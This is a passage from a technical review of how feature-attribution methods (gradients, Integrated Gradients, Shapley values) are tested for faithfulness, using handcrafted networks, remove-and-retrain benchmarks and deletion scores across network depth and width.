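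Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on two practical problems. In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default. They set each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so that ranking is more useful to an applicant who wants a different decision from that model. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the fitted model had left out.

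Both models were linear or nearly linear, and anyone could read their weights, so the dispute about suppressors is not about the size of the test network. A small network makes the dispute easy to see but does not settle it.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) question what it means for a model to use a feature. In the two-feature example, the model's output is s, which is independent of x₂. When the noise rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the output does not change. The gradient with respect to x₂ describes how the output changes when only x₂ changes, but x₁ and x₂ are correlated in the data.

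Haufe and colleagues propose a necessary condition called the Statistical Association Property, under which a feature may receive a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and both versions of Shapley values violate it. Perturbation tests do not detect these violations. Blanking out x₂ changes the output to s + n, which is less accurate, so a map scores better on the test if it highlights x₂.

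More broadly, they object that developers design an algorithm first and decide afterwards what its scores mean. They want researchers to formally define the question first. For example, a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors, while a physician who wants to check that a diagnosis rests on relevant biology needs to know how those features relate to the disease. No single map provides both kinds of information. They consider axioms such as Sensitivity(a) useful checks, but not a definition of a correct explanation.

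Gjølbye and colleagues look for a middle way. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one input with a linear model, then uses nearby training data to convert the weights into a pattern. They relate the data to the approximation's output and not to the true label, because using the label "would explain the task, not the model". They illustrate it with three features:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

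The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The derivative of this product with respect to the suppressor x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely zero. PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of almost zero, but it needs representative training data near the input, which may not be available.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from a dataset and a model's predictions, without access to the model, so it can only aim to be true to the data rather than to the model.

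By the standard of faithfulness, the gradient's score of −1 for x₂ is correct, because it reflects what the network computes. The score is misleading only if a reader takes it to mean that x₂ carries information about the label. Kindermans and colleagues therefore found a serious limit on what gradient-based maps can be used for, but the gradient in their example still describes the model correctly.

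### What a failure proves

The strongest reason to use simple networks is logical, and it does not depend on suppressors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, point out that developers usually present an attribution method as suitable for a whole class of networks. They call a method faithful across a class if its faithfulness score reaches some threshold on every network in the class. A single network can refute this claim:

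1. The method is supposed to be faithful for every network in a class, such as all ReLU networks.
2. The test network belongs to that class.
3. The experimenters know the correct explanation for the test network.
4. The method's explanation falls below the threshold.

If a method fails on a simple network, it is not faithful across the class of networks that network belongs to. Good results on larger networks don't change this, though the method's defenders can make a narrower claim. But if the method passes, the experimenters have learned about only that one network. To prove that the method is faithful across the class, they would have to check all the other networks in it or find a mathematical argument that covers them.

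A failure on a simple network can be enough to refute an explanation method. Saturation, for example, can be produced with a single ReLU unit. Passing a test on a simple network is weaker evidence, because some failures build up with depth, as with the LRP variant that Sixt and colleagues studied, and a shallow network may not reveal them.

A critic can still object that a method's developer may promise only that it works on trained image classifiers, which would make a failure on a two-input model irrelevant. Hand-set weights may also differ so much from trained ones that the test network falls outside the class of networks the method is meant to explain. Finally, the correct explanation may be disputed, as it is for suppressors.

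A failure on a simple network shows that a method is not reliable on every network, but it does not show that the method will fail on a large one. That requires separate evidence, so Kindermans and colleagues also tested VGG-16.

### Setting the weights by hand

Artificial data alone do not guarantee that the correct explanation is known, because a trained network may not rely on the intended features. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data while ignoring the objects at the centre. A benchmark based on both sets of objects would have penalised an explanation map for correctly leaving out the central ones.

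They therefore set the weights by hand as well. Their main network finds the most common of several target colours in an image. One group of ReLU units outputs 1 when the red value of a pixel equals a chosen integer and 0 for any other integer, and two similar groups check green and blue. The next unit computes

ReLU(red match + green match + blue match − 2)

which is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every pixel of a target colour contributes equally to the count, so the experimenters know which pixels should receive credit and that the credit should be equal.

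One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, compared with about 1.2 million parameters for ResNet-8, a small residual network. Zhang and colleagues chose this scale so that the network could plausibly count as an ordinary image classifier. A network with a known computation does not have to be tiny. Researchers also build transformers with known computations by compiling programs into their weights.

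On this network, DeepSHAP, a method related to Shapley values, highlighted the right pixels but gave positive scores to some and negative scores to adjacent pixels of similar colour. If the input were a photograph, a researcher could not rule out that the network had treated those pixels differently.

### Unit tests for explanation methods

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to smaller pieces of behaviour. Just as software engineers use unit tests to check one function at a time, XAI-Units pairs artificial datasets with handcrafted networks that each perform one kind of operation, such as adding features or letting one feature cancel another. Like Zhang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues set the weights by hand because a network trained on the same data might compute something else.

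They also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on the same data, and ran every test five times. The table gives the mean squared difference between each method's scores and the expected scores for the handcrafted network, with the result for the trained network in brackets. Lower values are better. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by trying random orders of the features.

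| Test | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 (0.006) | 0.000 (0.003) | 0.000 (0.001) |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 (0.108) | 0.175 (0.060) | 0.055 (0.068) |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 (0.124) | 0.000 (0.084) | 0.073 (0.074) |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 (0.953) | 0.000 (0.345) | 0.000 (0.218) |
| Logical AND | 0.094 (0.066) | 0.000 (0.044) | 0.010 (0.045) |
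| Logical OR | 3.287 (0.066) | 0.000 (0.034) | 0.010 (0.034) |

All three methods pass the weighted sum test, as expected for a linear function. Gradient×Input fails badly when an input of zero matters, because it multiplies the gradient by the input and so gives it an attribution of zero. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of zero, which is highly relevant to a patient's prognosis. Integrated Gradients can avoid this problem with a nonzero baseline, because it multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline.

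Both gradient-based methods in the table fail when one feature cancels another. A network with a single unit shows how this can happen:

f = ReLU(x − 2c)

With x = 1, the output is 1 when c = 0, but the unit switches off and the output is 0 when c = 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero, so Gradient×Input returns (0, 0). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also returns (0, 0), because the unit stays off along the whole path. Completeness holds, since the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, but the map does not show that c cancelled x. Shapley values, with missing features set to zero, are (½, −½), because they include the case where x is present without c.

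The trained networks had smaller errors on this test, 0.108 and 0.060, so the weakness found with the handcrafted network is real but less severe in trained networks. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over several units, which makes the gradient less likely to vanish entirely.

A test of gradient shattering gave the opposite result. The test uses no ground truth and measures how much a map changes after a tiny change to the input. Integrated Gradients scored 1.9 on the handcrafted network and 17.9 on the trained ones, and Gradient×Input scored 1.9 and 96.6. The handcrafted network made the problem look much smaller than it was on the trained networks. An error's size on a handcrafted network is evidently a poor guide to its size on a trained one.

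Handcrafted networks are more dependable than trained ones for finding software bugs. In one test, some features raise the score of every class equally, so they don't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline instead of gradients, should give these features no credit. The version in Captum, a widely used library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to zero. On the trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test using only those networks would have missed the bug.

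Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on handcrafted networks may not represent real-world performance. They offer XAI-Units as a complement to other benchmarks and do not claim to rank methods definitively.

### Ground truth from interventions

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues try to obtain a known answer while still using trained networks. They criticise many earlier benchmarks for tabular data because the ground truth came from the process that generated the data, not from the model. These benchmarks also often gave a feature one importance score for the whole dataset, although its effect can vary between inputs. Classifiers made from explicit rules avoid some of these problems, but they can test only methods that need no access to a model's internals. They also criticise some image benchmarks for testing whether a map highlights the right place but not whether it assigns the right amount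 of importance.

Their alternative is to remove a component of the input and measure the change in the model's output:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without component j)

This resembles an ordinary perturbation test, but the data are designed so that images with parts removed are still familiar to the network. The framework builds on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds made from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Its training images include birds with missing parts. The test also does not require an accurate model, because the ground truth comes from the model's own behaviour.

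Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied this to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds with ResNet-50, and to a three-feature table with a small network of 128-unit layers. They compared each map with the ground truth on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the table, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.64. Both scored 0.38 on the silhouettes.

The two tests define importance differently, so their results don't establish that gradient-based methods work on small networks and fail on large ones. An intervention on the silhouettes removes a whole body part, while one on the table lowers a feature by a single step of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The output change for such a small step is roughly 0.01 times the gradient, so the plain gradient matches the table's ground truth almost by construction. Integrated Gradients instead measures the contribution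 of the feature's whole distance from zero.

Knowing exactly what a network computes does not determine a unique way to divide credit among its inputs. In the cancelling network above, f = ReLU(x − 2c), removing x from the input (1, 1) leaves the output at 0, while removing c raises it to 1. Removing one feature at a time therefore gives the ground truth (0, −1), whereas Shapley values give (½, −½).

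## The case for testing on the model being explained

Results on a simple network may not carry over to a real image classifier, so some researchers test explanation methods on the classifier itself. They treat an attribution map as a claim about one network. If a hospital wants to know why its classifier flagged a scan, a test on a smaller or larger network doesn't show whether the map explains that classifier's decision. On this view, a test network should have the same depth and width as the model being explained.

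Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a complex network, so testers usually rely on deleting pixels. The best-known way to make that evidence trustworthy replaces the model being explained with a retrained copy.

### What counts as the same model

Testing at "the model's own capacity" can mean at least three things:

- **Same weights:** the test uses the trained network itself.
- **Same architecture, retrained:** the test uses a new network with the same layers, trained from fresh random weights.
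- **Similar size:** the test uses another network with roughly the same capacity, perhaps of a different type.

Gradient-based explanations of two networks can differ even if the networks make the same predictions. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. For example, suppose a classifier assigns the label "yes" when its score h(x) = x is positive, so its gradient is 1. A second classifier has the score sin(50x) + 2 when x is positive and sin(50x) − 2 when x is negative, with a steep ramp joining the two pieces at zero. It assigns the same labels, but away from the ramp its gradient swings between −50 and 50. This is possible because the label depends only on the sign of the score. If the scores were identical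 everywhere, the gradients would be too.

Black and her co-authors retrained networks with a different random seed or with one training example changed. On a dataset of German credit applicants, networks of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

Changing the type of model can matter even more. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the Shapley-value explanations of models that made identical predictions on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' explanations was below 0.5. Explanations agreed much more between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models. In one example, two models rated a defendant as high-risk, but one gave the most weight to prior convictions and the other to age. The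 study did not cover images or gradient-based maps, but it suggests that matching a model's size is not enough.

### Deleting pixels without retraining

The deletion test is a perturbation test that keeps the original weights and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a fill-in value, a few at a time. The insertion test instead adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still describes these tests as a common measure of faithfulness, but uses two kinds of fill-in because the results are sensitive to that choice.

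In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) showed that the fill-in can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model. In the earlier forecast of capital, the first investment contributed more to the total, but an extra dollar in the second had more effect. Setting each investment to zero therefore ranks the first higher, as Gradient×Input does, while adding a dollar of noise to each ranks the second higher, as the plain gradient does. Picard and colleagues proved the general result for zeros and for uniform noise. They also ranked more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and the ranking varied widely with the fill-in.

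A deeper problem, raised by Sundararajan and his co-authors, is that the score may fall only because the altered image is unfamiliar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs then classified only 0.5% of the images correctly. New networks trained on the damaged images reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on clean images. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

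Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this does not make the original result ambiguous. The features changed, and the model's prediction changed as a result. They write that if the damaged input had been familiar, "we would be talking about a different model".

They still consider the test misleading, for another reason. Suppose someone trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then deletes each word by replacing it with a placeholder. The model never saw the placeholder in training, so its output for the placeholder depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Every importance score is a comparison with that arbitrary output, so the explanation partly reflects the random seed, when people expect it to reflect what the model learned from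 data.

Picard and colleagues found no existing fill-in that both removes information and keeps the image similar to the network's training data. The insertion test gave more stable rankings than deletion, but 80% of its score came from images that were still very unlike the training data.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and her co-authors responded with ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets.
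2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks with the same architecture on the modified training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure their accuracy on the modified test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

Lower accuracy after removing the pixels a map marks as important indicates a better map, because more of the useful information is gone. If removing random pixels lowers accuracy at least as much, the map does not identify the informative pixels.

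Before applying ROAR to a large network, Hooker and colleagues checked it on a linear model with 16 features. Even a test meant for the architecture people want to explain needed a simple case with a known answer. They generated the data as

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label indicates whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of the vector **a** are non-zero, so only the first four features contain z. The rest of the formula is noise, including the component η, which all 16 features share.

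They tested the worst possible ranking, which places the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed features without retraining the model, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained, as ROAR requires, accuracy held until all 12 were gone and the test began to remove informative features, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

The ranking did a bad job of ordering features by how much information they carry about the label. But the 12 features contain η, which a linear model can use to cancel the same noise in the other four. These 12 are suppressor variables, and the original model relied on them, so the rapid fall without retraining partly reflected how that model worked. ROAR's validation counted a feature as important only if it is informative about the label, which is one position in the dispute over suppressors.

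### What ROAR found

Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three sets of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). All the networks were ResNet-50s, and each accuracy below is an average over at least five networks. As a second control, they ranked pixels with a Sobel filter, which detects edges without using the network.

| Pixels removed (90%) | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
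|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient, with sign | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal on all three datasets, at every level of removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse still on Birdsnap, where accuracy stayed at 65.02% after the top 90% of pixels were removed. Only two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, were clearly better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. The two are nearly the same when the average gradient is close to zero.

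The bad result comes partly from using signed gradients. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive gradient to the most negative, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as one of the least important. Simonyan's original saliency map uses absolute values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, the basic methods did slightly better than random. This result is still weak, but it is much better than the one in the table.

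Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the others. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the top 10% of SmoothGrad's pixels reached 64.64% accuracy, compared with 37.24% for a random 10%. In the removal test, networks trained on only the bottom 10% had reached 65.02%, so either end of the ranking contained nearly all the information. They preferred the removal test because it separated the methods more clearly, but the two tests lead to opposite conclusions about SmoothGrad.

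### What the retrained network learns

The most direct objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those pixels were not useful to the original network or the same information exists elsewhere in the image.

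The second possibility is a real weakness. Suppose two features are always equal and a network uses only the first. A faithful map assigns all the importance to that feature. The test then removes the feature and trains a new network, which uses the second and loses no accuracy, so the faithful map appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing pixels at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would occur once the last copy was removed. That can reveal the redundancy, but not which copy the original network used.

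Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, make the same distinction between what a model has learned and what the data contain. They also explain how negative scores can distort the result. Suppose pointed ears appear in 90 pictures of cats and 60 pictures of foxes, and a network treats them as evidence for "cat". The ears get positive scores in the cat pictures, so ROAR removes them, but they get negative scores in the fox pictures, so they stay. Before the removal, 40% of the pictures with pointed ears showed foxes. Now all of them do, which makes the ears a better clue than they were in the original data.

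Cai and colleagues reproduced the worse-than-random result on three smaller image datasets. When they then kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, Integrated Gradients did better than SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. They take this as a sign that the new test works, because theory predicts that order. This is weak support, since the test is meant to find out whether the methods favored by theory are actually better.

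### The shape of the hole

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can then classify the image by the position of the hole. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network on only the shapes of the removed regions, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

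Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. When the test removed the most important pixels first and filled them with the usual fixed colour, the rankings of eight methods with and without retraining had a correlation of only 0.15. With the new fill-in, the correlation was 0.84. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary, so the test can use the model's original weights. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

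ROAD does not remove every effect of shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps with a standard filter that used neither the network nor the image. Such blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

The reason appears to be that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. When a test removes scattered pixels, the remaining ones still show most of the picture, whereas removing a solid block removes whole parts of the object. Song and colleagues compared the two methods on CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. Retrained networks were 62% accurate when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but 5% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as an excellent explanation, although it contains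 no information about the network.

Blurring might also genuinely improve some maps, because a filter can reduce noise without adding information. That can't explain the random rectangle's result, which also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects. Some of their large advantage may come from the shape of the regions they select, but we can't tell how much from ROAR scores alone.

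Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, checked ROAR against a known order. They took Grad-CAM maps for a residual network and added increasing amounts of noise, so that each version should be worse than the one before. In their set-up, a correct ranking would give a correlation of −1. On CIFAR-100 the correlation was +0.99, which means ROAR ranked the maps in almost exactly the reverse order. The preference for blurry maps can't explain this, since noise makes a map less blurry. Zheng and colleagues suggest that information leaking through the holes left by removed pixels and trouble in training may be responsible. ROAR did better on noisy versions of SmoothGrad-Squared, with a correlation of −0.66.

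### The cost of retraining

Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets, counting both the removal and the keeping tests. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs for a single architecture. Sarpong and Commey call retraining one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, but note that the computation required has confined it to small-scale use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, applies ROAR to CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Researchers have returned to simpler tests because testing on the full-size architecture takes so much computation.

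Cai and colleagues fine-tune the original network, keeping its hidden layers fixed and retraining only the final layer, which turns their output into class scores. This takes about a hundredth of the time of full retraining and stays closer to the model being explained. Integrated Gradients did well on this test with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but was almost indistinguishable from random with SwinT, an image transformer. The result therefore depended on the architecture, as someone who insists on testing the actual model would expect.

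Zheng and colleagues propose F-Fidelity, a test that fine-tunes a copy of the network once, on images with random parts missing, and then uses that copy to evaluate every explanation method. Because the missing parts are random, the copy can't learn to infer the label from the holes that a particular method makes. For the noisy Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, the correlation was −0.60, which has the right sign but still falls short of the ideal −1. However, the copy's weights differ from those of the network that produced the maps.

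### Training the model to expect deletions

Hase and colleagues avoid the copy by changing how the model itself is trained. For each training example, they add a second version with randomly chosen words removed. The model that people will use has then been trained on inputs with missing words, so a tester can delete words without retraining anything. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar procedure on the language model RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets.

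Training a model on inputs with words deleted changes the test results, and not always in the same direction. Hase and colleagues deleted the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest and measured the fall in the model's confidence. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, confidence fell by 34 points for ordinary models and 43 points for models trained with deletions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell by 17 points for ordinary models and 12 points for those trained with deletions.

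This only helps people who can still choose how to train their model. Using the same procedure on a finished model produces new weights, so the test results apply to those weights and not to the original model.

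## Do explanations get worse as networks get deeper and wider?

Much of the disagreement about test networks depends on whether attribution maps become less faithful as networks grow. If they do, a good result on a small network is weak evidence about a large one; otherwise, the small network is a fair substitute and needs much less compute.

An early hint came from *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019), which compared explanations by eye. It applied a range of methods to a photograph labelled "baseball", using several image classifiers of increasing complexity. The methods seemed to differ more from each other as the classifiers got more complex, and some produced very sparse maps for the deeper ones. Alber saw a similar contrast between two other examples. When a handwritten-digit classifier mistook a 3 for a 2, several methods marked the top stroke as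 strong evidence for a 2. When VGG-16 classified photographs, the maps were less intuitive and differed a great deal.

The baseball comparison used one image and no measurements, and photographs are harder to classify than digits whatever the network. The methods could also disagree more because some got worse while the best stayed as good as before. To find out whether the maps get worse, researchers need a score they can compare between networks.

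### A score for comparing networks

The usual deletion test doesn't fairly compare explanations across networks, because its result depends partly on how confident each network tends to be. Two networks could rank the parts of an image identically and still get different scores because one gives more extreme probabilities.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, proposed the in-domain single-deletion score to avoid this problem. It works as follows:

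1. Divide the image into 16 patches.
2. Delete one patch by setting its normalised pixel values to zero, and record how far the network's score for the correct class drops. Restore the patch and repeat with the next one.
3. Add up the attribution map's values within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all the test images.

A score of 1 means that the map always ranks the patches in the same order as the deletions do, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. For example, suppose there are only four patches, the drops are 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the map's sums are 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. The map has swapped the second and third patches, so two of the ranks are off by one. The rank correlation is

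1 − 6 · (1² + 1²) / (4 · (4² − 1)) = 0.8

A network with outputs twice as large would have drops of 10, 4, 2 and 0. Their order is the same, so the score is still 0.8.

"In-domain" refers to the training data. To include images with missing patches in that data, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune each network on images, half of which are missing one random patch. The patch's position is unrelated to the label, so the network can't use it as a clue, whereas retrained networks in ROAR can use the positions of removed pixels. Each network also needs to be fine-tuned only once for all the explanation methods.

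Fine-tuning changes the weights, which matters if the goal is to test the exact model being explained. The change appears to be small. For ResNet-50, the probability of the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. Replacing the zeros with random pixels or a blurred image gave nearly the same ranking of methods, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.96, although the choice of fill-in can change which method ranks first in other deletion tests.

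### Scores on ResNet-50

Hesse and colleagues scored 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50 and two networks designed to make their predictions easier to explain.

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.070 |
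| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 (explainable by design) | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33 (explainable by design) | 0.797 |

Even the best general-purpose method, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of random pixels, reached only 0.255, which is only slightly better than chance at ranking the patches. SmoothGrad made Integrated Gradients considerably worse, although ResNet-50 is deep enough for its gradients to contain noise that SmoothGrad could average out.

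### Scores fall with depth and width

Hesse and colleagues then compared ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. The scores fell as depth increased, and VGG networks of different depths showed the same trend. To isolate width, they compared ResNet-50 with a wide version that has the same number of layers but more channels. Almost every method scored lower on the wide network.

They report these comparisons only as graphs. For each comparison, the table therefore gives the direction of change for most of the methods tested, along with the network's accuracy after fine-tuning.

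| Network | Accuracy | Scores compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6% | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9% | Lower |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8% | Lower still |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | Lower |
| VGG-16 | 72.1% | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.7% | Lower |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.1% | Higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or biases | 73.3% | Higher still |

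This is the most direct evidence that small networks make explanation methods look better than they are. It covers many methods and two families of networks, all tested on the same images.

Differences in accuracy may complicate the comparison, because every network with lower scores than ResNet-50 is also more accurate, and every network with higher scores is less accurate. Hesse and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. ResNet-152 may be harder to explain because the gradient passes through more layers, or because the network has learned more complicated features that let it classify more images correctly. Comparing ordinary trained networks can't separate these two possible causes.

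ResNet-152 and the wide ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate, but deepening the network lowers the scores more, relative to the accuracy gained, than widening it does. Accuracy alone therefore does not explain the lower scores. A tester who can match only the depth or the width of the target model should probably match its depth.

### Causes other than size

Size alone is a poor predictor of how well explanation methods score. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, more than five times as many as ResNet-50, yet the methods score higher on it. ViT-B/16, a transformer that splits an image into patches, has about 86 million, and the methods score lower on it. VGG-16 is shallower than ResNet-50, which fits the trend with depth. But it also lacks the skip connections that slow gradient shattering, so shattering alone would not obviously explain the higher scores.

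The clearest evidence comes from the two modified versions of ResNet-50 in the table, which have the same depth and width as the original. Removing batch normalisation raised the score of every method tested, and removing the remaining biases raised almost every score further. Hesse and colleagues found the same on VGG-16.

A property of ReLU networks may explain part of this. Without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along the straight line from a zero baseline to the input, so a feature can't saturate on the way. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients then agree, and their scores add up to the network's output. The one-unit example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), saturates because of its constants. Batch normalisation also adds constants, so removing it removes some of the biases. Hesse and colleagues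 suggest this as one possible reason for the improvement, but they also consider that normalisation itself may do harm.

Design can matter more than any of these changes. B-cos ResNet-50 is nominally as deep as the standard network and almost as accurate (75.8%), but its built-in explanation scored 0.314. BagNet-33 scored 0.797 with an accuracy of 68.4%. It processes small regions of the image separately and combines the evidence, so deleting a patch removes little more than that patch's contribution.

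BagNet-33's success also reveals an assumption in the test. Deleting patches one at a time measures their importance well if the network adds up separate contributions, but less well if the patches interact. Suppose a network recognises a dog if either of two patches, a and b, shows one, and a third patch c adds a little evidence:

f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.1c

With all three inputs at 1, deleting a or b alone doesn't change the output, because the other dog is still there. Deleting c lowers the output by 0.1, so the deletion test ranks c first. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns (½, ½, 0.1), which ranks c last. The rank correlation is therefore −1, the worst possible score, even though most people would consider the map reasonable.

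Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores combinations of patches. They argue that any explanation has to simplify, because only the network itself is an exact account, and that no single simplification is correct. The argument is fair, but it doesn't settle why the score falls with depth. The maps may be noisier in deeper networks, or deeper networks may combine distant parts of the image in ways that deleting single patches doesn't capture.

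### Localisation scores stay flat

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, May 2026) seems to point the other way. It tested the common assumption that deeper networks learn more meaningful features and therefore produce better maps. The study compared 11 models: ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, DenseNets with 121 to 201, and two vision transformers with 86 million and 303 million parameters. Some started from random weights and others from pretrained ones, and each was trained with three random seeds.

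The models solved yes-or-no tasks on three datasets: chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and others, photographs of pets, and X-rays that might show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). People had marked the relevant region in each dataset, such as the animal or the diseased tissue. Cedro and Chlebus explained 200 test images per seed with five methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (an estimate of Shapley values based on gradients), Grad-CAM, and a method that shuffles patches between images.

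Their main measure is relevance rank accuracy, the share of the map's K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the marked region, where K is the number of pixels in that region. A random ranking scores about the fraction of the image that the region covers. The table gives the results for the plain gradient on ResNets trained from scratch.

| Network | Pets | COVID-19 | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
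| Random ranking (approximate) | 0.297 | 0.181 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.337 | 0.283 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.341 | 0.290 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.331 | 0.288 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.345 | 0.286 | 0.020 |

On the pet photographs, the score rose from 0.337 to 0.345 while the number of layers increased more than fivefold. The larger transformer did slightly worse than the smaller one (0.320 versus 0.343).

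Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests for an effect of size, one for each combination of dataset, method, measure and family of networks. They found no significant difference in 48. In the other 42, the largest network came first in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in 31. This split is weak evidence that smaller networks do better, because it is close to what chance would produce. If size had no effect, the largest of four ResNets would come first a quarter of the time, the largest of three DenseNets a third of the time, and the larger of two transformers half the time. Most of the significant differences were tiny.

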